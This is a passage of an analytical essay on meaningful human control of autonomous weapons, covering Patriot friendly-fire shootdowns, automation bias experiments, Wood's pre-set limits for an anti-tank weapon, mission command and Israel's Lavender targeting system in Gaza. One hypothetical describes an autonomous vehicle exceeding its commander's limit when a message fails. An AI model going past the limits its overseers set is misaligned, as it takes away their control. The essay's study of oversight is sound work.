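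The two figures differ so much because there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every Iraqi missile. If Iraq had fired one missile instead of nine, and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, two of their three targets would have been friendly. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic way of operating was designed for heavy missile attacks and suited these conditions poorly. For an operator wondering whether to believe the symbol on her screen, the share of alarms that are false matters more than the share of flights that end safely. The tracking condition does not specify which of them a regulator should measure. (Wood objects to the condition on different grounds, which concern weapons that nobody can recall.)

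Tracing is also difficult to measure, because it depends on how much understanding is enough and who must have it. Some people knew about the Patriot's weaknesses. Hawley had warned the Army about over-reliance on automation in 1992, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. But the people who commanded the batteries had not taken in his warning. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar case, in which programmers understand a machine's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the machine. They count this as a failure of tracing because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility.

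However, their definition only requires someone to be "in the position to understand". Senior officers could have read the results of the exercises, so a generous reader could say that the Patriot met it. The stricter reading is more useful, because test results in a file don't help an operator who has a minute to decide.

A newer version of the account better explains the Patriot's failure. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish *proximal* reasons, which concern the immediate action, from *distal* ones, such as a person's plans and values. A self-driving car may brake and merge perfectly but fail to respond to its passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. The Patriot responded to the proximal reason of stopping whatever was heading for the battery, but not to the distal reason for deploying the battery, which was to protect coalition forces, including their pilots.

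Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this distinction to AI systems that take many actions without a person reviewing each one. They argue that people then have to exercise more of their control beforehand, by setting rules, limits and conditions under which the machine must hand a decision back, and by revising these after seeing how it behaved. Their main example is software that answers a researcher's email, but the British inquiry's findings fit the proposal well. People could have narrowed the missile criteria, loaded the codes and routed aircraft away from the batteries before the Tornado took off.

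This kind of control can be no better than the planning behind it. Commanders had revised their procedures to add the standby rule after seeing the system fail. If Hawley's account is correct, that rule meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire ten days after the Tornado shootdown.

### How much control for which weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini think that different weapons can need different kinds of control, but that people must always keep three roles. A *fail-safe actor* stops a malfunction from turning into an unlawful attack. An *accountability attractor* is someone who can answer for violations of the law. A *moral agency enactor* ensures that a moral agent, not a machine, makes the decisions that affect the lives and dignity of the people under attack.

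How much control these roles require depends on what the weapon does and where. Israel's Iron Dome shoots down rockets, and few governments object to letting it choose its own targets. Israel's Harpy NG drone can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and civilians may come into its path during that time.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a scale with five levels of human control over targeting. At the first level, a person chooses each target. At the second, she picks from a machine's list, and at the third, she approves or rejects a machine's choice. At the fourth, she has a limited time to veto that choice, and at the fifth, she has no part in it. A Patriot in automatic mode is at the fourth level.

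Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the higher levels of control by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow less control only by international agreement, and only for specific weapons and uses.

The Patriot shows why the agreement would have to cover uses as well as weapons. It does a similar job to Iron Dome, so a general exception for missile defence would have permitted how it was used in 2003. A narrower exception might allow automatic fire only in airspace closed to friendly and civilian aircraft. But treaties take years to negotiate, and the airspace over a war can change in minutes. States would also need evidence about how each weapon performs, which armed forces often keep secret. The Defense Science Board's full report on the Patriot, for example, is classified.

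Strict control over every use would also have drawbacks. After a Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No more missiles came, but Hawley writes that the change effectively removed the batteries from the war, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission to shoot at it.

### Trusting the machine

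*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants. It can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem the machine has not flagged. Hawley considers unwarranted trust a major cause of the Patriot shootdowns. Long periods without an error make operators complacent, and watching a screen where nothing happens is exhausting. An American general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

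Trusting the machine is not always a bias, though. In Iraq, nine of the Patriots' 11 targets were missiles, so a crew with no other information would usually have been right to believe the screen. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence that the screen was wrong. Their commanders had trained them to trust the system, then sent them out without the codes and communications that might have provided such evidence.

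Experiments can separate bias from reasonable trust, because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. In "Bending the Automation Bias Curve" (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers told them that the suggestion came from either a person or an AI system, and varied how well tested they said this adviser was. Some suggestions were wrong.

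People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and the description of the adviser also affected how much they relied on it. If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new weapon could make them trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it. Hawley made a similar complaint about the Patriot crews, whose training he thought was too short and relied too much on drills.

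A second group of researchers, Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested decisions to kill in "Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill" (2024). Participants in a simulation decided whether people they had glimpsed were enemies or civilians, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decision, which made them considerably less accurate than they had been on their own.

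Participants in both studies were mostly members of the public looking at pictures, and nobody would die if they were wrong. Trained crews might resist bad advice better, or they might accept it faster when a missile seemed to be coming at them. The findings still cast doubt on the value of a person's approval as a safeguard. The same doubt applies when officers approve targets from a database, as Israeli officers did with Lavender in Gaza.

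The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Hawley is less hopeful because he thinks people are so bad at supervising automated systems that it is unreasonable to expect them to do it reliably. He reports that the Army now teaches crews to question the system's classifications, but that similar incidents still occur in tests when events don't follow the script.

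A human check can increase the number of errors. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms, of which 950 are correct and 50 are false. An operator catches 30 of the false alarms but wrongly dismisses 57 of the correct ones, so her check raises the number of errors from 50 to 77. Whether the check is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It might well be worthwhile over Kuwait, where a false alarm could kill a friendly crew and Iraqi missiles were rare, but it might not be during a heavy missile attack on a city.

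Human error led the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. Investigators blamed stress and scenario fulfilment, in which people interpret information to fit what they expect. Ding cites later studies that point to information overload and awkward displays. In the 1970s, an engineer who had served in Vietnam had argued for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in combat had to work this out themselves by comparing readings taken at different times.

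Such accidents continue. In December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two friendly Super Hornets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. In March 2026, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15s without killing anyone. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) noted that week that early reports differed on whether a Patriot or a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

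### The nearest operator

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that operators of automated systems can absorb the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She compares them to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little experience of flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes more than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

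Unlike Sparrow, who worried that no one would deserve the blame, Elish worries that it will fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. Requiring a human operator for every weapon could make her problem worse, because it supplies a person to blame without necessarily giving that person real control. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, makes a similar point about drone swarms in disaster relief. He argues that people must be able to understand and contest what a system does, and that organisations must assign responsibility explicitly to keep it from falling on whoever was nearest.

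The Vincennes case fits Elish's description well. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the 153-page official report and none to RCA, the company that developed the Aegis system. He notes that the members of such inquiries are typically military operators, who tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials.

The Patriot cases fit less well. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the attack on the F/A-18 after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was judging with hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. But Central Command announced that it would discipline no one, and the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible. The Army also asked Hawley's laboratory to study the operators' vigilance, but the researchers warned against blaming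 operators too much and pointed to design decisions made years earlier.

Sparing the operators leaves open who should answer instead. Baum and colleagues, like Himmelreich, think a person can owe an explanation without being at fault. Their *strict moral answerability* applies to people who had an earlier opportunity to take precautions, so a person can be responsible without having control at the moment of the attack. Officials who knew that the IFF system performed badly in exercises would have to explain why it had not been fixed by 2003, even if they had acted reasonably. The tactical director would have to explain his order, but not the design that caused it to result in a launch.

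Explaining a shootdown is easier for an institution than punishing someone for it, but the Army and its commanders did not readily explain these. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18 shootdown, and its summary left out why the operators had mistaken an aircraft for a much faster missile.

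## An anti-tank weapon beyond recall and control set before launch

People were in or on the loop at the Patriot batteries and still had little control over what they shot down. The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that, conversely, people can have meaningful control over a weapon they cannot stop. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, describes an anti-tank weapon whose sensors detect a tank's radar profile, the noise of a heavy engine and vibrations in the ground. He bases it on two real weapons, the Brimstone missile and an American munition called BAT. Wood's weapon can distinguish a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm machine. In the version discussed here, nobody can call it back after launch.

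### Limits in place of a recall button

Wood thinks the person who deploys this weapon controls it by deciding before launch what it could hit. The hardware sets the outer limits. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a tall building. Within those limits, the deployer chooses where and when to use the weapon, and can set it to switch itself off after an hour. She can keep it out of farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out but tanks may still be moving.

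She also chooses the target settings. She might require all three sensors to agree before the weapon strikes. On soft ground, where a tank hardly shakes the earth, she might switch off the vibration sensor so that the weapon does not miss its targets. If she expects both military and civilian vehicles, she can add a camera, raise the confidence required to strike, or load a list of markings that identify vehicles the weapon must not attack.

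Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the *policy loop*, in which people set the rules, and the *firing loop*, in which the machine applies them. He argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop, so a deployer who has written the rules for every strike does not also have to decide on each one.

Wood calls a system *will-extending* if a competent user decides what she wants and the system carries it out. If she wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and the weapon does that, each strike follows from her decision. A *will-offloading* system takes over the decision. His main example is decision-support software whose recommendations an officer accepts because she trusts the machine more than herself. On this account, an officer who approves every strike such software recommends can have less control than one who chooses a weapon's targets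 before launch and approves no individual strikes.

### The same weapon by night and by day

In the following invented example, the weapon attacks 95% of the tanks and 90% of the bulldozers it meets. The army launches enough of these weapons to attack everything they recognise in one valley. The last two rows add a thermal camera, which reduces the rates to 80% for tanks and 10% for bulldozers.

| Launch | Vehicles running in the valley | Expected attacks on tanks | Expected attacks on bulldozers | Share of attacks that hit bulldozers |
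|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 19 tanks, 1 bulldozer | 18.05 | 0.9 | About 5% |
| Day | 5 tanks, 15 bulldozers | 4.75 | 13.5 | About 74% |
| Night, with camera | 19 tanks, 1 bulldozer | 15.2 | 0.1 | About 0.7% |
| Day, with camera | 5 tanks, 15 bulldozers | 4 | 1.5 | About 27% |

The software is identical in the first two rows, so the difference comes entirely from when the deployer launched. This strongly supports Wood. Even with the camera, the weapon does worse by day than the cruder version does at night, so a commander would learn very little from a test score for the weapon alone.

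A limit on payload, by contrast, reduces the number of drivers killed but not the proportion of attacks that are wrongful. If the army sends only four munitions by day without the camera, about three of them will hit bulldozers.

### The thermostat

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that autonomous weapons would fail their tracking condition, because such weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything that matters morally around them. Wood answers with the example of his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F. A colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition, and a cold room could make him ill. That is a moral reason to turn up the heating, but the thermostat cannot respond to it.

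Wood then imagines a smarter thermostat that learns to keep the room at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to him. When he wears a thick sweater, it cools the room, and his colleague suffers. He can change the settings only early in the morning, and he forgets to. Wood says the thermostat was under his control all along, and that he failed in his duty to his colleague. He takes the same view of someone who fires a gun blindly into the air, who controls the gun and is using it criminally even though he does not control where each bullet lands.

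These examples show that a person can be to blame for what a system does even if the system doesn't respond to moral reasons. But people also want control to provide protection, and the colleague in the thermostat example can blame someone but is still not protected from the cold. Wood's treatment of the gun is also hard to reconcile with his later requirement that users be competent enough to foresee what their systems will do, since a man firing blindly cannot foresee whom he will hit.

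Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could also reply that their tracking condition applies to the person and the machine together. A deployer who waits for night because farmers work by day is responding to the farmers. She would have chosen another valley if she had learned of bulldozers in this one. Wood's limits then look like a way to meet the condition, at least until launch. If a farmer starts his tractor ten minutes after launch, neither the weapon nor its deployer can respond.

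### Mines, missiles and individual attacks

Campaigners have asked for more than rules set in advance. Article 36 wanted human control over individual attacks, including a positive action by an operator. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2016 that "Humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a ban could guarantee this. The best argument for their view is that a rule written hours before a strike cannot take account of the circumstances that make that strike lawful. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and it is often feasible for a person to check the target shortly before the strike.

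Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise because it would prohibit any weapon that works off the loop, including missile defences that few people object to. Heller (2023) notes that armed forces have long used autonomous weapons such as the Phalanx, an automatic gun, for defence. The demand could also rule out munitions that split into several warheads, since each warhead might count as a separate attack. Wood adds that if control had to continue until impact, anti-tank mines, fire-and-forget missiles and long-range artillery would all be suspect. Just Security's *Defining meaningful human control* similarly holds that any usable definition must fit accepted practice, such as letting a pilot with only seconds to act fire at an aircraft she cannot see.

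But these weapons resemble Wood's in different ways. The pilot selects one aircraft, so her case shows only that a person can exercise control through instruments. An artillery crew selects a place, and the shell usually arrives before much can change there. An anti-tank mine is the closest comparison, because the person who lays it chooses the place and a rough class of target, which is anything heavy enough to set it off. She may not control when it goes off, and a loaded farm lorry could trigger it years later. Wood accepts that precautions must become more extensive as the time and distance between release and impact grow. By that standard, a weapon that switches itself off after an hour is an improvement on a mine.

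The missile-defence argument defeats a rule that allows no exceptions, but not the approach of Amoroso and Tamburrini, who would require strict control by default and let states agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses. An object approaching a warship at several times the speed of sound is almost certainly a missile, whereas a heavy vehicle in a field may well be a tractor. Someone can therefore accept the Phalanx and still want a person to check the vehicle before a weapon strikes it.

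The dispute also depends on what counts as one attack. Wood points out that in law the word can cover a larger operation rather than each strike. If the raid on the valley is one attack, the deployer who planned it has controlled an individual attack, which meets the campaigners' demand. But an army could also call a month-long hunt across a province one attack, and then the demand would exclude nothing.

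Heather Roff, who developed the idea in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), has since moved closer to Wood's position. In a 2024 essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that the original argument never required physical control over the weapon. She understands human control as all the structures people create to manage war. This broader definition can still exclude weapons, because she considers a weapon impermissible if it does not comply with the resulting rules.

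### A bomb and a drone

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that the principle of distinction governs attacks rather than weapons. A grenade cannot distinguish one person from another, so the soldier who throws it has to. Likewise, using an anti-tank weapon that confuses tanks with bulldozers may be unlawful near a building site, but that does not make the weapon unlawful everywhere.

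Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians on its staff, and assumes that proportionality would permit up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the attacker expects it to kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that the law requires the attacker to use the drone, unless the army needs it for something else, because attackers must minimise harm to civilians.

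One objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner because he is near a target, while the drone kills him because its software has classified him as one. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. The person who sends it is aiming at the command centre, as she would be with the bomb. This is persuasive, partly because the cleaner is more likely to survive the drone than the bomb.

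The conclusion is harder to apply to the anti-tank weapon. People chose the command centre as a target, but perhaps nobody has seen any tanks in the valley. The law requires attackers to direct an attack at a "specific military objective", and lawyers could dispute whether "any tanks in this valley tonight" is specific enough. It probably is if a scout watched an armoured column drive in at dusk. The comparison with a bomb also leaves out other options. If the army has a drone with an operator and a working radio link, the duty to minimise harm may require it to use that drone instead of a weapon nobody can recall.

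### Control across an organisation

Treating the deployer as one person is a simplification, because armed forces divide the work of attacking among many people. Before an aircraft takes off, for example, planners may set the objective, analysts study the area, lawyers review the target and specialists choose the munition, so each controls part of the attack. Merel Ekelhof examined this division of work in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) and concluded that "meaningful human control" is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role, and that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate. She had already criticised the debate's narrow focus in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018).

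The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* describes a strike that kills six non-combatants, after which the public asks whether the operator had control. The essay argues that the public should also ask about the designers and the campaign planner who authorised the weapon to strike in remote areas.

Dividing control this way can improve it, because an analyst may know when the farmers plough and an engineer will know that the weapon confuses bulldozers with tanks. But somebody has to put the two facts together. In the case of the Patriot units, the organisation had a warning that did not reach the people at the consoles. The officer who approves the launch should therefore be required to ask both the analyst and the engineer.

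### Command instead of control

Some researchers would replace the word "control". In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an *advance control directive* for machines that act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. She models it on advance care directives, in which patients record what doctors may do to them if they later become unable to decide. Commanders would first train with the system in simulation, where engineers would slow down a cyber-defence program so that people could examine each decision, and speed up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for long periods.

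This would give Wood's deployer a practical way to learn what she is authorising. But the medical comparison is limited, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander's directive imposes risks on other people.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) takes the term from Devitt but bases its version on mission command, a practice that goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper argues that continuous supervision wastes the speed of autonomous machines and gives the enemy a radio link to attack.

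Their example is a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to consult him before any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle messages the commander, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when he hears about it partway through.

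Exceeding a limit in this way is sensible for an ambulance but could be disastrous for a weapon, whose limit might be the line between a battlefield and a village. Wood's deployer has control because the limits hold whatever happens, while the vehicle's commander relies on the machine to judge when an order's purpose justifies exceeding a limit. The vehicle proposal also requires good communication between commander and machine, which Wood's weapon does not have after launch. "Command" can therefore describe two very different amounts of delegation, and a treaty that used the word would have to specify which one is meant.

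### What the weapon does to its user

Wood assumes that the deployer knows what she wants and then picks a tool for it. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), rejects this view of technology. She argues that the available weapons influence which goals people pursue and how they justify them. For example, an army that owns a weapon for finding tanks in empty valleys at night may begin to plan its battles around those conditions.

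Schwarz thinks artificial intelligence also weakens the abilities that moral decisions require. Besides automation bias, she points to opaque software and to frequent updates that can make people's understanding of it outdated. She also sees speed as a problem, and one of her examples is the Phalanx, which completes its task in seconds. Wood considers such defences unobjectionable because people set their rules beforehand, whereas Schwarz doubts that anyone can control them once the shooting starts.

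Schwarz writes mainly about systems that still have a person in the chain, so some of her criticisms do not apply to Wood's deployer, who may have hours to plan and no recommendation to approve. Opaque software is still a problem for that deployer, however. Schwarz retells a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that seemed to find camouflaged tanks in photographs but was actually recognising cloudy skies, much as the wolf-and-husky software relied on snow. A deployer who relied on that network could restrict it to a certain valley and hour but would still be wrong about what it was detecting.

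The planning may also depend on software. If a program predicts that only one bulldozer will be in the valley tonight, and an officer accepts this without checking, she has handed it the judgement that was supposed to make the weapon an extension of her will. Wood accepts that design and training affect whether decision-support software helps or replaces its user. The same must be true of software used to set an autonomous weapon's limits.

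Schwarz's largest claim is that soldiers who rely on such systems will gradually lose their capacity for moral judgement. This is hard to test, and she gives no measure of how much capacity is enough. She doubts that people can have morally meaningful control over these weapons, but still values the phrase "meaningful control" in law as a way to preserve some human involvement.

### Good faith, known ground and fixed software

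Wood assumes that armed forces and manufacturers are trying to obey the law. He argues that if they are not, no rule will matter and discussing control is pointless. But many failures involve no contempt for the law. The officers who sent a Patriot battery to Kuwait without its codes were presumably not trying to break any rule. A commander who means well might launch at dusk, while the farmers are still out, because the enemy column will be gone by midnight. Engineers could help by building the weapon so that it will not launch without a time limit and stores its settings for an inquiry.

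The deployer also has to know the area. If six bulldozers are running in the valley at night instead of one, the weapon can be expected to hit 5.4 of them on average, and the share of wrongful attacks rises from about 5% to 23%. Her estimate of how many are running could easily be that wrong. Farmers might start ploughing at night because drones hunt by day, or the enemy might run heavy engines near houses as decoys. Wood points out that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air, but they can change much more in an hour. This is a reason for setting a short time limit and launching soon after someone has checked the area.

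His remaining assumption is that the weapon does not learn in the field. He calls human control over the weapon's programs crucial to his argument, and expects that armies should not deploy weapons that learn during use. This assumption is the easiest to satisfy, because engineers can freeze the software before launch. But freezing the software does not make it understandable, and a network that had learned to recognise clouds instead of tanks would continue to do so.

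### Where Taddeo and Wood still disagree

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood sets aside Taddeo and Blanchard's objection about unpredictability because he thinks they define autonomous weapons as machines that learn or otherwise become unpredictable, while many of the weapons he defends are extremely predictable. He slightly overstates the difference, since their definition does not require learning and also covers his anti-tank weapon.

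Still, their strongest arguments concern machines that adapt, and are much weaker against a weapon with fixed software and a few sensors that runs for an hour. Wood does not defend a weapon that learns during an attack. So the two sides may disagree less about the simplest and the most adaptable machines than their conclusions suggest.

The remaining disagreement is partly about weapons in between, such as one with an opaque neural network that stopped learning before launch. Wood would restrict its area, hours and targets until the remaining risk was acceptable for the mission. Taddeo and Blanchard would object that no amount of testing can reveal everything the network might do within those limits. If the limits confine the weapon to a valley that contains only tanks, a surprising choice of target may do little harm, but if the valley also contains tractors, sparing them depends almost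 entirely on the network.

Wood also disagrees with Taddeo and Blanchard about blame. If the weapon hits a bulldozer, both sides can blame a deployer who knew it could make that mistake and launched it beside a building site. If it fails in a way nobody foresaw, Wood still attributes the result to the people whose will the weapon extends, while Taddeo and Blanchard think it would be unfair to blame them. Attributing the result to the deployer may be enough to require an explanation, but Wood needs a further argument to show that the deployer did something wrong.

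The anti-tank weapon could also strike a crew that is trying to surrender. If the crew has climbed out and left the engine running, the weapon has no sensor that could detect the surrender. Wood notes that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them, so it requires less of a distant pilot than of infantry a few metres away. Taddeo and Blanchard could answer that soldiers never agreed that an enemy could reduce its duties to them by choosing a weapon that detects less. Wood says a weapon's limitations determine where an army may use it, and does not regard them as an excuse. An army that followed this view might attack only moving columns, whose crews are much less likely to be surrendering.

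## Lavender in Gaza and human approval of machine-chosen targets

Israeli intelligence officers have described something close to Wood's will-offloading in the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, interviewed six of them for +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that a program called Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war officers did almost no checking before approving attacks on the people it marked. The Israeli military denies much of this.

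Under the standard definitions, Lavender is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, and a person approves each strike. Critics say that the army still delegated the decision to the system.

### How the officers said it worked

In earlier wars, according to the officers, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An officer first had to gather evidence of the man's rank, find his address and work out when he was home. This was slow, but there were only a few dozen names on the list. On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The army then decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target who could be bombed at home, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

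The Israeli army used Lavender to find suspected members of Hamas and of a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers gave the software data about known members, and it learned which characteristics they shared. It then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people.

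A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, does not name Lavender but suggests characteristics that a program like it could use. They include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phone or address. Civilians also change phones and addresses in a war, when they lose their phones or flee their homes.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was right in 90% of cases. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that the only check on a junior target's identity was whether he was a man, because the military wings have no women. B. spent 20 seconds on each person and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had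 "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a marked man came home. The army then bombed the house, usually at night. For junior targets it used unguided bombs, because guided ones were scarce and expensive. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the rules allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The limit fell to five for a time and then rose again. For some senior commanders it was more than 100. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the war against Islamic State, has said that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

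### What the military disputes

In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024), the military describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about militants, and denies using artificial intelligence to identify them or predict who they are.

| Point | The officers | The military | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
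| What Lavender does | Rates people by their likeness to known militants | Organises intelligence from several sources | In a 2023 lecture, a Unit 8200 colonel described software that rates people in this way |
| People marked | Up to 37,000 | The database is not a list of people to attack | None published |
| Checks on a junior target | His sex, in about 20 seconds | An analyst must independently verify every target | None published |
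| Error rate | About 10%, known in advance | No figure given | The army's own sample, which it has not published |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 or 20 for a junior militant | Commanders assess each strike separately and never accept excessive harm | By UN figures, 6,120 of those killed in the first month came from just 1,340 families |

The lecture is the best evidence against the denial. The colonel said his staff ranked the results and set the threshold for an attack, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the military uses no such system, unless he was describing a different program. The UN figures are consistent with a policy of bombing homes, but they do not show what limit the army had set on civilian deaths.

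The dispute over checks is harder to settle. The military mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if the officers had ignored their directives, but they say the army told them no further checks were needed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that outsiders cannot fully assess such claims without access to the systems, but concludes that the evidence suggests the army used them more for speed than for accuracy.

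The officers also disagree with each other. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while another said that the army did not add everyone Lavender had marked to its tracking software until some weeks into the war. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

### The record up to 2026

More soldiers have spoken since. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, introduce their documentary of the same name, the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They interviewed 24 soldiers, mostly intelligence officers, and conclude that the army deliberately killed civilians on a mass scale, as a matter of policy. They note that a UN commission has called it genocide, which Israel rejects. Twenty-four witnesses are more persuasive than the earlier six, but the two groups may overlap, because Abraham and Szor had already used some of the testimonies in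 earlier investigations. The soldiers in the film also speak anonymously because they fear retaliation.

Defenders of the army object that these witnesses saw only part of the process. Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, argues that intelligence and casualty estimates were inputs to decisions, not the decisions themselves. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe and says the system was meant to limit casualties.

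Grobman's point has some support in the original report. B. said his approval was still subject to an examination of collateral damage, so his 20 seconds were not all the human attention a strike received. But that later check concerned the other people in the house and could not reveal that the targeted man was a civilian. Zlochin's doubt is harder to apply to an officer who says he personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes.

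The destruction is now much better documented than the software. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a Gaza Health Ministry count of more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and reports that Israeli military officials had accepted a figure of about 70,000 the month before. These totals cover the whole war, and no public source separates out the deaths from strikes that began with a Lavender rating. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with a German news site, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis concluding that Lavender violates humanitarian law. Criminal accountability for harm of any kind has been rare. Owen (2026), in *Israel’s military ‘justice’ system is working exactly as intended*, counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since October 2023.

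### What an officer can judge in 20 seconds

At 20 seconds each, an officer working without a break could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift and all 37,000 in 26 shifts. Twenty seconds is enough to tell whether a voice is male, but not to find out whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing or drives an ambulance, or whether his phone used to be someone else's. B. said the most common mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A check on the target's sex would catch this only if the new owner was a woman.

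But B. approved dozens of people a day, not 1,440. At his speed, 60 approvals take 20 minutes. In half of an eight-hour shift, he could have given each of those 60 people four minutes. If 50 officers had divided the whole list of 37,000 and spent half an hour on each person, they could have finished in about 46 eight-hour days.

That would have slowed the bombing, and B. recalled superiors shouting at his unit for more targets. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide because a missile seemed to be coming at them. There is no such deadline when the target is a suspect at home with his family. The army may lose track of him if it waits, but it has to weigh that risk against the chance of killing the wrong man, which nobody can do in 20 seconds.

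### What 90% accuracy means

If Lavender was wrong about 10% of the 37,000 people it marked, it marked 3,700 by mistake, or about one in 600 of the people in Gaza who were not militants. The 10% matters more to an officer deciding whether to approve a strike, just as the share of alarms that are false matters more to a Patriot operator.

The true error rate may have been higher. B. said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days when they didn't have enough targets. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 people with the highest ratings are civilians, and 30% of the next 10,000 are. Lowering the threshold to include both groups would raise the error rate from 5% to 17.5%, but a sample taken from the first group would still show 5%.

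Whether a result counts as correct also depends on the definition of a militant. One source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted it as correct when Lavender marked a rescue worker as a militant.

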